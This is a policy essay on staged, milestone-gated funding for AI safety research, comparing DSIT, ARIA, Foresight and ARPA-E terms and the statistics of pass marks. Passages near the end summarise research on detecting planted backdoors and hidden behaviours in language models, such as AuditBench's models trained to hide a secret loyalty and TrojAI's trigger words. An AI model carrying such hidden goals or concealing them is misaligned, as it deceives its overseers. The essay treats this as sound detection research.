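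In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) used a nationally representative survey of US professors to separate the effects of a grant's size and length. They asked each professor how a hypothetical grant of random size and length would change their research. Longer grants made tenured professors, but not untenured ones, more willing to take risks. Smaller grants made professors more likely to choose projects less related to their current work, while larger grants made them more likely to expand existing projects. But a realistic change of 15 to 30 percent in a grant's size or length shifted the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

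This suggests that a small first award alone does not push researchers towards safe work. But the professors would have received the hypothetical grants in addition to their jobs and existing grants, and a team with no other income might react differently. Because the survey randomized the offers, it shows how their terms affected the professors' answers, though people may not do what they say they would. Each grant also had a fixed size and length, so the survey did not test the threat of losing funding partway through. Given the result on tenure, a longer grant may do little to encourage risk in small safety groups whose members have no job to return to.

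### The financial guillotine

Myers and Tham conclude that grant design probably matters more for who applies than for what the recipients then do. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*, argue that it also affects which projects funders can accept. In their model, each funder applies one policy to all its projects, either seeing every project through or stopping those whose first phase goes badly. Researchers dislike being stopped, so they prefer a funder that continues. But that funder has to pay for the second phase of every failure, and some projects are worth starting only if the funder can avoid this cost.

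Two hypothetical projects illustrate the trade-off. Each has a £50,000 pilot with an even chance of good results and a £450,000 main phase. If the funder stops a project, its researchers lose the equivalent of £60,000 in income and reputation, and the funder has to compensate them in some form.

| | Steady project | Bold project |
|---|---|---|
| Value of finishing after a good pilot | £590,000 | £900,000 |
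| Value of finishing after a bad pilot | £430,000 | £0 |
| Average gain if the funder always continues | £10,000 | −£50,000 |
| Average gain if the funder stops after a bad pilot | −£10,000 | £145,000 |

The steady project is worth funding only if the researchers can count on finishing it, while the bold one is worth funding only if the funder can stop it. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf would call the bold project more experimental because its pilot reveals more about its value. A funder known for stopping projects will therefore deter some applicants, especially those with steady projects or a strong fear of failure, but it can fund bolder ideas than a funder that never stops them.

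This is compatible with Manso's argument, which concerns the researcher's choice of project after the funder has agreed to pay. The same gate can make researchers more cautious and the funder bolder, and we can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf also show that if researchers fear failure enough, every funder may choose to tolerate failure to attract them, which leaves nobody to fund the most experimental projects.

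Their paper offers a model and anecdotes but no test on data. In later work on venture capital, Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that investors had begun to give small sums to more start-ups and were more likely to abandon them. This favoured ideas whose prospects could be tested quickly and cheaply, and reduced the share of complex technologies, for which early tests cost more and are less informative. This bias has little to do with how risky a project is. A project that will probably fail can still get funding under gates if early tests would expose the failure, while a theoretical alignment project with no results for two years may lose out even if it is fairly likely to succeed.

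A shortage of later money can also make funders cautious. *Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) uses a related model to show that investors choose less innovative firms from the start when they expect future funding to be limited. Funders that don't need a profit have more freedom, and the 2013 paper mentions universities and government laboratories as places that tolerate failure and still produce radical work. Safety charities and public institutes are in a similar position. But when their budgets are fixed, each failing project they continue takes the place of a new one.

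### Making researchers less afraid of the gate

A funder that wants to keep its right to stop a project without pushing researchers towards safe work can try guaranteeing a minimum period before the first decision. This approach has the best evidence behind it. In the lemonade experiment, players did far better without the threat of an early end. The slow start of the Hughes investigators also suggests that some bold work needs several years before a funder can judge it fairly. The evidence for simply making grants longer is much weaker. The average professor in Myers and Tham's survey would have given up only about $50,000 of a grant to make it last another year. A guarantee should help most when it delays the first decision until a bold project could have produced some evidence. Guaranteeing two years wastes money if a three-month test can settle the question.

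Paying stopped teams a wind-down sum is cheaper than paying out the rest of their awards. For the two researchers looking for a lie-detection signal, three more months of pay would cost £40,000, while the rest of a £300,000 award would cost £260,000. The payment also makes stopping less painful while leaving the funder free to stop, as the guillotine model requires. The evidence for such payments is thin, however. The laboratory result is mixed, and nobody has separated the effect of the Hughes programme's two years of support from that of the rest of the package.

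A funder can also judge what a team has learned instead of whether its idea worked. The first Hughes review seems to come close to this, but none of these studies tests it separately. An idle team can claim to have learned something, so the funder has to examine the work. Researchers may also doubt that they can fail without being punished. Manso describes how Bank of America turned 25 branches into test sites for new services and gave the team responsible a target failure rate of 30 percent. Only 10 percent of its experiments failed in the first year, because the team feared losing the bank's acceptance if too many did. As Azoulay told MIT News, "The researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished." A funder might be more convincing if it published how often it has continued to fund teams after a negative result.

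The theoretical case for letting researchers change direction is strong. In the gold-prospecting game, a player who had to stay at the second mountain after a failure would average only 0.7 finds instead of 1.025, and would do better never to try that mountain. Manso also shows that researchers need prompt feedback to know when to switch, which a funder can give at a review where no money is at stake. The only direct evidence is again the Hughes package, although the US Air Force's better results from open competitions also suggest that freedom to choose the work helps.

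Azoulay and colleagues describe how Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, applied to the NIH in 1980 with three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. The NIH awarded the grant, and Capecchi put almost all of it into the third project. The method worked in time for the grant's renewal in 1984, and he shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007. He later wrote that the funding would have ended abruptly without strong data by then. An agreement that paid only for milestones on the two approved projects would have prevented him from using the grant this way.

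## How gates are written into grant agreements

The wording of a grant agreement largely determines when each payment is made, what happens after a bad result, and whether a researcher can quietly switch projects, as Capecchi did. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has published a standard agreement for those Alignment Project grants that it funds. DSIT also funds the AI Security Institute (AISI), which leads the programme.

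The agreement is a template, with blanks for the project, budget and milestones. It still has a drafter's query in the margin and cross-references to a nonexistent "paragraph 0", so signed versions may differ in places. It covers only some of the programme's grants, and DSIT warns applicants that the other funders may use different terms.

Applicants could not negotiate the DSIT terms. AISI's *How to apply* gave successful applicants one week to review and sign them, but AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gave two. A team has more influence earlier, when it refines its proposal with an AISI research sponsor, because the description of the work and the performance measures become part of the agreement.

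### Payment after the work is done

DSIT pays in monthly instalments. For each month, a schedule lists the deliverables, the amount and the date or milestone for payment. The team submits a claim after doing the month's work and paying its own bills. Before paying, DSIT must be satisfied that the team has delivered the work and paid for it in full. It may refuse a claim that is late, incomplete or poorly documented.

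A missed deliverable can therefore cost the team money it has already spent. Suppose the two researchers looking for a lie-detection signal have promised a finished dataset for March, and the experiment that should produce it fails. DSIT could refuse to pay their costs for March. The researchers would be safer promising something they can deliver even if the experiment fails, such as a written account of what they tried.

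Payment in arrears also means that a team needs savings. Claims are due by the tenth working day of the following month, and DSIT pays within 30 days of approving them. The table shows a hypothetical three-person team that starts on 1 January 2027, spends £30,000 a month and pays its costs at the end of each month. In this example, the team claims on the last permitted day, DSIT approves the claim at once, and the money takes the full 30 days to arrive.

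| Date | Event | Team's own money in use |
|---|---|---|
| End of January | Team pays January's costs | £30,000 |
| 12 February | Team claims for January | £30,000 |
| End of February | Team pays February's costs | £60,000 |
| 14 March | DSIT pays for January | £30,000 |
| End of March | Team pays March's costs | £60,000 |

The amount then varies between £30,000 and £60,000 until the work ends. The team needs about two months' costs in the bank, which is a third of the value of a six-month grant. It would need only one month's costs if it claimed on 1 February and DSIT paid before the end of that month. But the agreement sets no deadline for approving a claim. If approval took three weeks, the money for January might not arrive until 4 April, when the team would already have spent £90,000.

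A university can usually cover such a gap, but a small non-profit may not be able to. The team needs DSIT's written consent to borrow money in connection with the grant. It would also be in default if it couldn't pay its debts on time, even if DSIT's slow payment was the cause. Independent researchers may be better off than a small organisation with its own bank account. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that AISI expected to pair most independent researchers with a host that would receive and manage the grant. A host with reserves could pay the salaries while it waited for the money.

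These terms improve on AISI's earlier practice. The Challenge Fund originally paid only after a project was complete, so the same team would have had to cover £180,000 itself during a six-month project. About three months after the fund opened, AISI switched to monthly payments to ease cash flow, particularly for smaller organisations.

For the Alignment Project, AISI may also consider a single advance payment in exceptional circumstances. It decides case by case and writes the arrangement into the agreement. How much the advance helps depends on when it is deducted from the team's claims. If a £30,000 advance replaces the payment for January, the team's shortfall still reaches £60,000, but a month later. If DSIT pays for January as usual and deducts the advance from the final claim, the shortfall never exceeds £30,000.

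### Monthly reviews and the right to leave

The template has DSIT review the grant every month, using the team's report on its progress against the agreed performance measures. The clause itself refers to an "annual review", so DSIT may have adapted it from an agreement for longer grants. After considering any points that the team raises, DSIT may do one or more of the following:

- let the work continue as planned
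- increase or reduce the grant
- redefine the performance measures
- require the team to take steps to improve its work
- recover money that the team has not spent
- end the agreement.

A team that has to improve its work must submit a plan that sets out the problems, the steps it will take to fix them and a timetable. In practice the review may be fairly informal. AISI told applicants to expect monitoring in proportion to the project's size and length, typically including a monthly call with the research sponsor.

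Either side may also end the agreement without giving a reason, on 30 working days' notice (about six weeks). DSIT's covering letter reduced this from three months. DSIT does not pay redundancy costs for the team's staff, and it may ask the team for a written plan to close the project or hand it over.

This weakens one of the advantages of a signed award. In Manso's model, researchers explore more if the funder makes a binding promise to continue through early failure. A funder that can leave on six weeks' notice has promised very little, even if it has signed for the whole amount. DSIT might still be patient, and a reputation for patience would help, but the agreement doesn't require it.

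The notice period also limits how much money a monthly gate can save. AISI recommended that projects it funded directly last only four to six months. Suppose the three-person team has a six-month grant, and DSIT decides on 14 April, after seeing three months of results, that the idea won't work. Notice would run until 27 May. If DSIT pays for work done during the notice period, stopping saves little more than June's £30,000 of the £180,000 grant. With grants this short, the decision whether to make another award matters most for the funder's budget. Monthly reviews could save much more on the two-year projects that other funders in the coalition might support.

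### When progress is unsatisfactory

A team is in default if it "fails, in the Authority's opinion, to make satisfactory progress" (the Authority is DSIT). This clause does not explicitly require DSIT to act reasonably, although the agreement does elsewhere, for example when DSIT decides that money from another funder could damage its reputation.

There are good reasons to leave the assessment of progress to someone's judgement. Nobody can define satisfactory progress on half a proof in advance, and a rigid test would favour work with predictable results. The template also names an AISI research lead as the grant manager, so the person judging the work may well understand it. But a team that can't predict how DSIT will treat a negative result has a reason to avoid projects that might produce one.

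This is less of a problem when a team can meet its performance measures even if its idea fails, as with the lie-detection team's test on 31 May. DSIT could still call the team's progress unsatisfactory, but that would be harder to justify.

Several other defaults are unrelated to results. A team is in default if it starts more than three months late, fails to file its accounts with the relevant regulator, or goes more than six months past the end of its financial year without providing independent assurance that it used the grant properly.

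After a default, DSIT may suspend payments, reduce the grant, demand back some or all of the money it has paid, or end the agreement. If it thinks the team can fix the problem, it must first explain what is wrong, how to fix it and by when, and give the team a reasonable opportunity to do so. If it thinks the problem can't be fixed, it may act immediately.

This procedure works better when a report is missing than when the research idea is wrong. If the lie-detection signal doesn't exist, extra work won't produce it. The sensible remedy would be to try something else or to stop and publish the negative result, but either would depart from the agreed work.

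Clawback, the power to demand money back, would be especially hard on a team that DSIT pays in arrears. The team has already spent every pound it receives, so it would have to repay the money from other sources within 30 days. AISI describes a milder approach in its answers to applicants. If a team can't complete its project, a formal review may lead the funder to end the grant or request a partial refund "unless valid reasons are provided". AISI doesn't define a valid reason, so a team with a speculative idea would do well to ask before signing whether a carefully established negative result counts.

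A team that disagrees with a decision has limited options. Both sides must try to resolve disputes in good faith. Most complaints go first to the grant manager and the team's representative, then to more senior people if unresolved after 15 working days. But DSIT excludes from this procedure any dispute about its right to withhold money or end the agreement, and these disputes are the most likely to decide whether a small group survives.

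### Who may change the research

DSIT may change the funded work, including its scope and the size of the grant, by giving reasonable written notice. Any change the team makes without approval, however minor, is a default. Capecchi's switch would certainly have counted as a default. A team can ask for a variation, which both sides must sign, but DSIT may attach further conditions.

A public funder needs a rule like this, or a team could win a grant for alignment research and spend it on something else. How much the rule restricts honest researchers depends on how the agreement describes their work. The lie-detection team would be confined to one method if its task were "train this type of detector on these two models", but could try several without asking for approval if the task were "find out whether a model's internal activity reveals what it is withholding".

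Guidance notes in ARIA's *Standard Grant Funding Letter* (2024) recommend the looser kind of description, with enough detail to check that researchers are spending the money on its intended purpose and enough flexibility to leave them "a degree of freedom" in their decisions. The notes also suggest using agreed outputs only to establish whether the researchers have performed a task. If ARIA's staff follow this advice, a well-run experiment with a negative result should pass.

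### How other funders' terms compare

ARIA's agreement resembles DSIT's. Researchers need written consent to change the work, either side can end the agreement without giving a reason, and the funder has similar powers after a review. But ARIA reviews quarterly, and its terms are more favourable to researchers who run into trouble.

Under ARIA's agreement, researchers who perform poorly are in default only if they fail to improve after completing an agreed plan, and there is no separate default for unsatisfactory progress. ARIA may reclaim the whole grant for bribery, fraud or an unlawful subsidy, but not simply because the research failed. Both sides sign a written variation for any change after a review, although researchers may not unreasonably refuse a change that ARIA requests. The dispute procedure has no exception for decisions to stop paying.

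Ending an ARIA grant without a reason requires 60 days' notice. ARIA then pays the unavoidable costs of cancelling subcontracts, and may pay the normal contractual or statutory costs of letting go named staff hired for the project. These payments are a modest version of the wind-down payment that could make a gate less frightening. ARIA also allows a grant to follow a lead researcher to a new organisation if everyone agrees, whereas AISI told Alignment Project applicants that a move to another university would end the agreement.

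However, cash flow can be worse under ARIA's terms. ARIA also pays in arrears, either monthly or quarterly. On quarterly terms, the three-person team would claim for April to June in early July and might not receive the money until early August. By then it would have paid four months' costs, or £120,000.

Foresight Institute typically pays the whole grant in one lump sum and asks for progress reports twice a year (*AI Safety Grant Program*, 2025). When it uses tranches instead, it pays each one only after the team has completed and reported on the previous milestones. A team whose milestone depends on the idea working could lose the next tranche through bad luck.

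Coefficient Giving's practice is less clear. Its 2025 call, issued as Open Philanthropy, offered support ranging from quick grants for computing costs to start-up money for new organisations. The application terms made payment conditional on legal due diligence, a check on the recipient before the grant begins, but left open whether the money would be paid all at once or in parts. Foresight is therefore the better documented example of a grant paid up front.

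| Grant | Who decides | On what evidence | How often | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, Alignment Project | DSIT | Reports against performance measures | Monthly | Improvement plan, smaller grant, clawback or termination |
| ARIA | ARIA | Reports against agreed outputs | Quarterly | Improvement plan, changed grant or termination |
| Foresight Institute, tranches | Foresight | Completed milestones | Before each tranche | Foresight can withhold the next tranche |
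| Foresight Institute, lump sum | Nobody, once Foresight has paid | Reports twice a year | No later payment decision | No payment left to withhold |

A lump sum can be used in staged funding if it pays for a single phase, such as the lie-detection team's £40,000 pilot. The funder would learn as much about the idea as it would by paying in arrears, and the team would need no savings. Payment in arrears mainly protects the funder against paying for work that nobody did, which is a reasonable concern with public money.

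The lump sum exposes the funder to a larger loss if the team spends the money badly or gives up early. On a three-month pilot the funder can lose at most £40,000, which may be worth risking to attract teams that couldn't otherwise afford to start. Paying £1 million in advance for a two-year project is harder to defend, because the funder would have nothing left to withhold if the first few months went badly.

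### How often funders use these powers

Some of the most relevant evidence on whether funders use the powers they write into agreements comes from ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy research. Its staff can end a project, or shrink or extend its budget or timetable. In *Know when to fold 'em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) used the agency's internal data and found that staff changed projects frequently, especially their timetables, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance.

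Goldstein and Kearney also found that projects with a reduced budget or a shortened timetable were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than other projects that ended up a similar size. A project cut from three years to two, for example, would tend to produce less than one planned for two years from the start. This suggests that staff cut the weaker projects and so limited the agency's losses. It could also mean that the cuts did damage, for instance by forcing researchers to abandon work halfway. Short-term outputs are an imperfect test of such decisions, since bold work can take years to show results, as it did for the Hughes investigators.

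The study concludes that active management can make public research funding more productive if the funder is also willing to take large risks when choosing projects. This fits Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's argument that a funder able to stop projects can start bolder ones. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) also lists active management as one of the agency's three defining features, along with its leadership and the authority it gives programme directors. The assessment is only partly independent support, because it drew on an earlier working paper by Goldstein and Kearney. The committee also cautioned that its data covered only the agency's first six years, and that having all three features would not guarantee success.

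An older US scheme, the Advanced Technology Program (ATP), which helped companies pay for risky industrial research, made much less use of early endings. It made 768 awards between 1990 and September 2004, and 77 of these projects, or 10 percent, ended before completion. More than half of the 77 ended for business reasons, such as a change in the company's strategy or ownership. Only 14 percent of them, about 11 projects or 1.4 percent of all awards, ended for lack of technical progress, sometimes at a decision point that the participants had recommended. The true rate was probably somewhat higher, since recent projects still had time to fail, and some companies may have changed strategy because the research was going badly.

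By comparison, the funder in the earlier worked example stopped 74 of 100 projects, and staging was worthwhile only because it did. A funder that ends one or two projects in a hundred for technical reasons gains little from its right to stop, unless almost all of its projects are good or it saves a lot by shrinking the weak ones.

The SBIR programme stopped funding far more of its projects than ATP did. At least half of the National Science Foundation's first SBIR awards led to no second award. The two programmes funded different work, which limits the comparison, but they also had different defaults. An SBIR project ended unless the firm applied again and won, while an ATP project continued unless someone decided to end it. Officials probably find it easier to reject a new application than to cancel a grant that is paying people's salaries. If so, a funder that wants a strict gate should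 sign only for the first phase, because under an agreement like DSIT's it would have to actively end the grant.

The AI Security Institute's page on the Alignment Project does not include the number of grants that the funders later changed or ended, which is needed for a comparison with ARPA-E or the Advanced Technology Program. ARIA used such powers in AI safety when it cancelled its £18 million award, but one case doesn't show how often funders use them. DSIT could show this for its own grants by publishing how many monthly reviews led to each of the six outcomes. If nearly all the reviews let the work continue unchanged, applicants would have less to fear from the agreement than its wording suggests, and the funder would be getting little value from its gates.

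## What evidence justifies the next phase

A funder willing to stop projects still has to decide what would justify continuing one. The first evidence it receives is usually of effort, such as code, a dataset or a report delivered on time. This helps the funder judge the team but reveals little about the idea. The two researchers looking for a lie-detection signal could work carefully for three months and deliver everything they promised, even if the signal doesn't exist.

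Some funders combine effort and results in a single condition. Foresight Institute, for example, makes later tranches conditional on "using the grant funds wisely and achieving milestones". Wise spending is evidence about the team, while a milestone can test either the team or the idea, depending on its wording. A funder will learn more if it asks separately whether the team did the work and whether the idea now looks more likely to succeed. In speculative research, a good team will often do the work and find that the idea looks worse, which is a reason to end the project and welcome the team's next proposal.

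### What each kind of evidence shows

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Completed deliverables | The team does what it promises | Whether the idea works |
| A measured gain over a baseline | The method beats an existing one on this test | Whether it would on other tests |
| Replication by outsiders | The result doesn't depend on the original team | Whether the result matters |
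| Survival of an independent attack | The attackers found no flaw in the time they had | Whether better attackers would |
| An informative negative result | One version of the idea is probably wrong | Whether another version would work |
| A sharper research question | The team understands the problem better | Whether anyone can answer the question |
| Signs that the team can grow | The team could use a larger award | Whether the idea deserves one |

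A gain measured on one kind of test model may not carry over to others. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it. An AI agent identified the behaviour 35.5 percent of the time using ordinary conversation, and 58.0 percent with the best additional tool. Most of this gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The gain was modest for models that had learned from example conversations, and it largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. A team that tested its tool only on the document-trained models would have reported a much larger gain.

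Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced useful clues in separate tests but didn't help the agent, which sometimes ignored the clues or couldn't distinguish them from noise. A gate should therefore measure the result the funder cares about, in this case finding the hidden behaviour.

An outsider can replicate a result by rerunning the team's code on the team's data, which checks for mistakes and fraud. Building new test models from a written description of the method also checks whether the result depends on choices that the team never reported. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites a 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97 percent had reported statistically significant results, compared with 36 percent of the repeats. A full replication might cost as much as a £40,000 pilot, so it makes most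 sense before a large main phase.

A negative result is informative only if the test would probably have found the effect had it existed. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on detecting hidden behaviour planted in AI models, describes an inconclusive attempt to find the part of a model's internal activity that responded to a planted trigger word, "playfully". The researchers saw differences between the planted model and a clean one, but harmless words produced similar differences. They could not tell whether the signal was absent or their tool had missed it. Sheshadri and colleagues' test of "honesty steering", which adjusts a model's internal activity to make it more honest, was more informative because other tools had clearly helped on the same test. Honesty steering reduced the agent's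 success rate from 35.5 to 22.3 percent.

The lie-detection team could make its negative result more informative by first testing the detector on a deliberately strong signal. If the detector finds that signal but catches none of 20 ordinary lies, it probably detects fewer than 14 percent of such lies overall.

A more precise question can justify more funding before anything works. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) invited teams to build software for a £59 million programme of the same name, which aims to develop mathematical safety guarantees for AI. The agency offered £14.2 million for projects of 27 or 30 months, with a go/no-go decision after 12 months. Teams building the core software would pass if they had worked with the mathematicians whose theory it would implement to specify in full what it needed to do.

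A funder can check whether a question has really become sharper by asking what result would now count against the idea. If the question is "Can we detect lies from a model's internal activity?", almost no result would, because the question is too vague. "Does the signal remain after we train the model to hide it?" is sharper, because the experiment could show that the signal disappears.

ARIA also expected some of these teams to hire staff early, and those that passed could expand. A team that has recruited and kept good people is more likely to use a larger award well. But the funder should consider this only after deciding that the idea deserves more money, since a growing team also has more salaries to protect.

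### ARIA's eight-week cycles

The most explicit current design comes from another call in the same programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) offers £20 million for security-critical software, such as the programs that control remote access to servers. Three to six "blue teams" will receive about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. They will work in eight-week cycles, using AI to help write mathematical proofs that their software meets a precise specification.

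| Weeks | Activity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | A blue team builds a component and proves that it meets its specification | A proof that a computer can check |
| 7 | A separate red team tries to break the component | A report on the attacks, with enough detail to repeat any that worked |
| 8 | The blue team studies the report and agrees its next target with ARIA | A new target, based on what the team learned |

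The attack is necessary because software can be insecure even when its proof is valid. The specification may omit something important, or the proof may rely on other software that has a flaw. ARIA lets the red team watch the blue teams' work during the first six weeks to prepare attacks on their assumptions. No organisation can serve on both sides. The red team has a commercial service contract with payments tied to the cycles. It will cost £2 million to £3 million, which is 10 to 15 percent of the budget.

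A successful defence is stronger evidence when the attackers are good at finding flaws. Suppose half of all components contain an exploitable flaw. If the red team finds such flaws 80 percent of the time, a component that survives has a 17 percent chance of containing one. If the red team finds them only 20 percent of the time, that chance is 44 percent, only slightly lower than the 50 percent before the attack. One week may be short for a red team that has to attack several systems at once. ARIA could measure the red team's success rate by planting a few flaws and counting how many the team finds.

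Week eight is a mild phase gate. The main decision is what to build next, and a successful attack helps the team choose. Teams should therefore be less afraid of ambitious targets than they would be if a successful attack threatened their funding. ARIA also plans an interim milestone after three cycles. If a team reaches "a clear technical and deployment inflection point", ARIA may provide extra money for a more intensive phase. That phrase gives the agency a lot of discretion, but the call lists what ARIA will consider, including the precision of the specification, performance under attack and the prospects for adoption.

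The design suits software, which a team can build and attack within weeks, but a theorist might spend eight weeks on one lemma. It is too early to say how well the cycles work. ARIA planned to start the first on 1 September 2026, but its *Safeguarded AI* programme page still lists the successful teams as yet to be announced.

### Negotiating milestones in the US fusion programme

A programme in fusion energy has a longer record. *Retrospective on the Design and Implementation of the Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program* (Hsu, Wurzel and Subramanian, 2026) describes a US Department of Energy scheme that pays private companies fixed sums for completing agreed steps towards a fusion power plant, while the companies cover more than half the cost. The department chose eight companies in 2023 and had $50 million for the first 18 months. Hsu, Wurzel and Subramanian helped to run the scheme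 but have since left the department. Two of them now have financial interests in some of the companies, and the third's employer has some of the companies as clients. Their case for larger budgets and lighter terms therefore calls for some caution, but their account of what went wrong is frank.

Each company proposed its own milestones, with costs, drawing on its application and on targets it had set with investors. Officials accepted a milestone like "build and test a magnet" only if the company also said what it would measure and what level of performance it had to reach. Hsu and colleagues report that officials repeatedly asked companies what result would make them confident enough to take the next step. This is a good question for a safety funder too, because the team usually knows best where its idea might fail. But a team that needs the payment may name an easy target. The fusion companies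 had some protection against this, since their investors also wanted to know whether the technology worked.

The two sides also had to choose between a few large milestones and many small ones. A large milestone can show that a major risk is gone, and it involves less paperwork. Small milestones bring in money more often, but each one proves less. If each can also end the funding, a good project is more likely to be stopped by mistake. If each gate wrongly stops a good project 5 percent of the time, the project would survive three gates 86 percent of the time, but twelve only 54 percent. A funder can reduce this risk by using small milestones to release routine payments and allowing only a few large ones to end the project.

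The first round of negotiations over milestones took one or two months, but the legal terms took about a year, mainly because of disputes over intellectual property and reporting. Many companies then reduced the scope of their technical milestones to keep inventions outside the government's rights, so the programme checked less of the research than officials had wanted. By the time all eight companies had signed, in June 2024, many had finished or nearly finished their early milestones, so paying for those milestones could hardly have caused the progress, though it could still confirm it.

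Checking was also slow. Hsu and colleagues write that reviews and payments often took months, and that in September 2026 companies were still completing the final deliverables for the first 18 months. By then the department had paid $36.5 million of the $115.1 million it had committed. A safety team of two probably could not wait as long for payment as companies with hundreds of millions in private money.

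Hsu and colleagues would keep every company that meets its milestones, and they oppose eliminating a fixed number at each stage. They would give more money to those making the most progress, and cut or shrink those that fall behind. Under this approach, a good project doesn't lose its place merely because others did better, but a safety charity with a fixed budget may not be able to afford it.

### When the product is knowledge

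The fusion officials aimed for "insight and not oversight", leaving companies to decide which risks to tackle first. Hsu and colleagues justify this by noting that the companies and their investors were taking most of the financial risk. A safety group often has no investors and its funder may pay for everything, so the funder has more reason to ask why the team is testing an easy assumption before a doubtful one.

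Missing a target also means something different in research. A company that needs a magnet of a certain strength is set back if the magnet falls short, but a funder may learn exactly what it wanted to know from a detector that misses its target. If the team loses £50,000 by reporting 70 percent instead of 75, the funder is penalising honest reporting. It would do better to pay the team for completing the test properly, whatever the result, and use the result only to decide about the next phase.

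Research findings are also worth more when other people can use them. The fusion programme encouraged companies to publish in journals, but for a review they needed only a technical report detailed enough for experts to check. A safety funder could do the same and ask for a public version later, even when the result is negative.

### A gate for a detection method

A hypothetical team has a new method for detecting hidden objectives that researchers have planted in AI models. The best existing method finds 60 percent of them. The funder will pay for the main phase if the new method finds at least 75 percent. Whether this gate makes sense depends on how many models the team can test.

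The standard error measures how much a result typically varies by chance from one set of test cases to another. If each method faces its own set of *n* cases, the standard error of the gap between them is

√[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / *n*]

With 100 cases per method, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points. The 15-point gap is about 2.3 standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce. With 20 cases per method, the standard error is 14.6 points, so the gap is about one standard error. Two equally good methods would produce a gap that large in the new method's favour roughly one time in six, so a pilot with 20 cases per method can't support this gate.

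Even these figures may be too optimistic, because they rely on the central limit theorem, which makes the errors in large samples predictable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that error bars calculated this way are usually much too small when a test of a language model has fewer than a few hundred cases. The table below instead uses exact probabilities to show how often the new method would pass, treating the old method's 60 percent as known.

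| Test cases | Pass mark | Passes if it really finds 60% | Passes if it really finds 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 13% | 62% |
| 20 | 13 | 42% | 90% |
| 100 | 75 | 0.1% | 55% |
| 100 | 68 | 6% | 95% |

The funder's pass mark of 75 percent is too high, even with 100 cases, because a method that truly finds 75 percent of hidden objectives will score below it almost half the time. A mark of 68 percent would rarely stop such a method and would let through only 6 percent of methods that are no better than the old one. With 20 cases, no pass mark keeps both errors low.

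It could still use 20 cases as a rough filter. A pass mark of 14 would let through 79 percent of the better methods and 25 percent of those that only match the old one. These rates are close to the ones that made staging worthwhile in the earlier £50,000 pilot example. But if only one new method in ten is really better, about three-quarters of those that pass will be no better than the old one. Funding the next phase might be a reasonable bet, but the team couldn't claim to have beaten the baseline.

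The team can get stronger evidence from the same number of models by testing both methods on every model. Suppose that, out of 100 models, the new method succeeds on 20 where the old one fails, and fails on 5 where the old one succeeds. The gap is still 15 points, but it is now about 3.1 standard errors, because differences in difficulty between the models no longer add noise.

Running the method repeatedly on the same model helps much less than running it on new models. If the team runs its method five times on each of 20 models, and results on the same model have a correlation of 0.6, the 100 runs provide only about as much information as 29 independent runs. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times per model with each tool, for 896 runs per tool, but they had only 56 models and 14 behaviours to generalise from.

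The evidence must also include a count of false alarms, since a method that flags every model will find every hidden objective. About half of the 19,264 models that TrojAI built for its tests were clean. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms were a persistent problem, partly because ordinary training can give a clean model weaknesses that look planted.

Detection scores also depend on how a behaviour was planted. In one TrojAI experiment, researchers used a simple probe of a model's internal activity to detect when a planted behaviour was active. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, the probe scored 0.998 when training had placed the planted response immediately after its trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later. A test set with only immediate responses would make almost any detector look ready for the next phase.

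In a better version of the gate, the funder might supply 100 models with planted objectives, made in at least three different ways, and 100 clean models, none of which the team has seen. The team would run its method once on each model. It would pass if it found at least 68 of the planted objectives and raised no more than 10 false alarms.

A small pilot may not be able to afford that many models. TrojAI used test sets of 100 to 504 models in its early image and text rounds, but one of its rounds on large language models had only 12. Several safety funders could share the cost of a common test set. Until they do, a three-month pilot should have a gate that only rules out methods that barely work. With 20 cases and a pass mark of 11, a method that finds 75 percent of cases would pass 99 percent of the time, while one that finds 30 percent would pass 2 percent of the time.

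### A gate for theory

Theoretical work has no score of this kind. Suppose two theorists want to explain when a model that behaves well in training will also behave well in new situations. They have six months of funding and hope for two more years. Requiring the main theorem by month six would be unfair, but they wouldn't know what to aim for if the test were as vague as DSIT's "satisfactory progress".

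A fairer gate would list several acceptable outcomes. By the end of the first month, the theorists write down their definitions, their main conjecture and three concrete cases that a successful theory would have to explain. They pass at month six if they have produced any one of these:

- a proof of a special case that both sides agreed at the start was hard enough to matter
- a counterexample to the conjecture, with a revised version that avoids it
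- a proof that the conjecture follows from a simpler statement that other people could work on
- an argument that the whole approach fails, with a different approach that avoids the problem.

Two outside theorists, one chosen by each side, then spend two paid days reading the work. They answer the same written questions. Is the argument correct? Which of the agreed outcomes has the team reached? What could another researcher do with this work that was impossible six months ago? If both reviewers find that the team has reached an outcome, funding continues. If they disagree, the team gets three more months' pay and a third review. If both find that it has not, funding stops after a final payment for writing up what the team tried.

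This gate could still stop theorists who are close to a proof, and the reviewers may share the same blind spots. The gate's main advantage is that the team can pass by discovering that it was wrong, provided it also finds a better direction. A good argument that no such direction exists would end the project, but the theorists should be able to cite that argument as a success in their next application.

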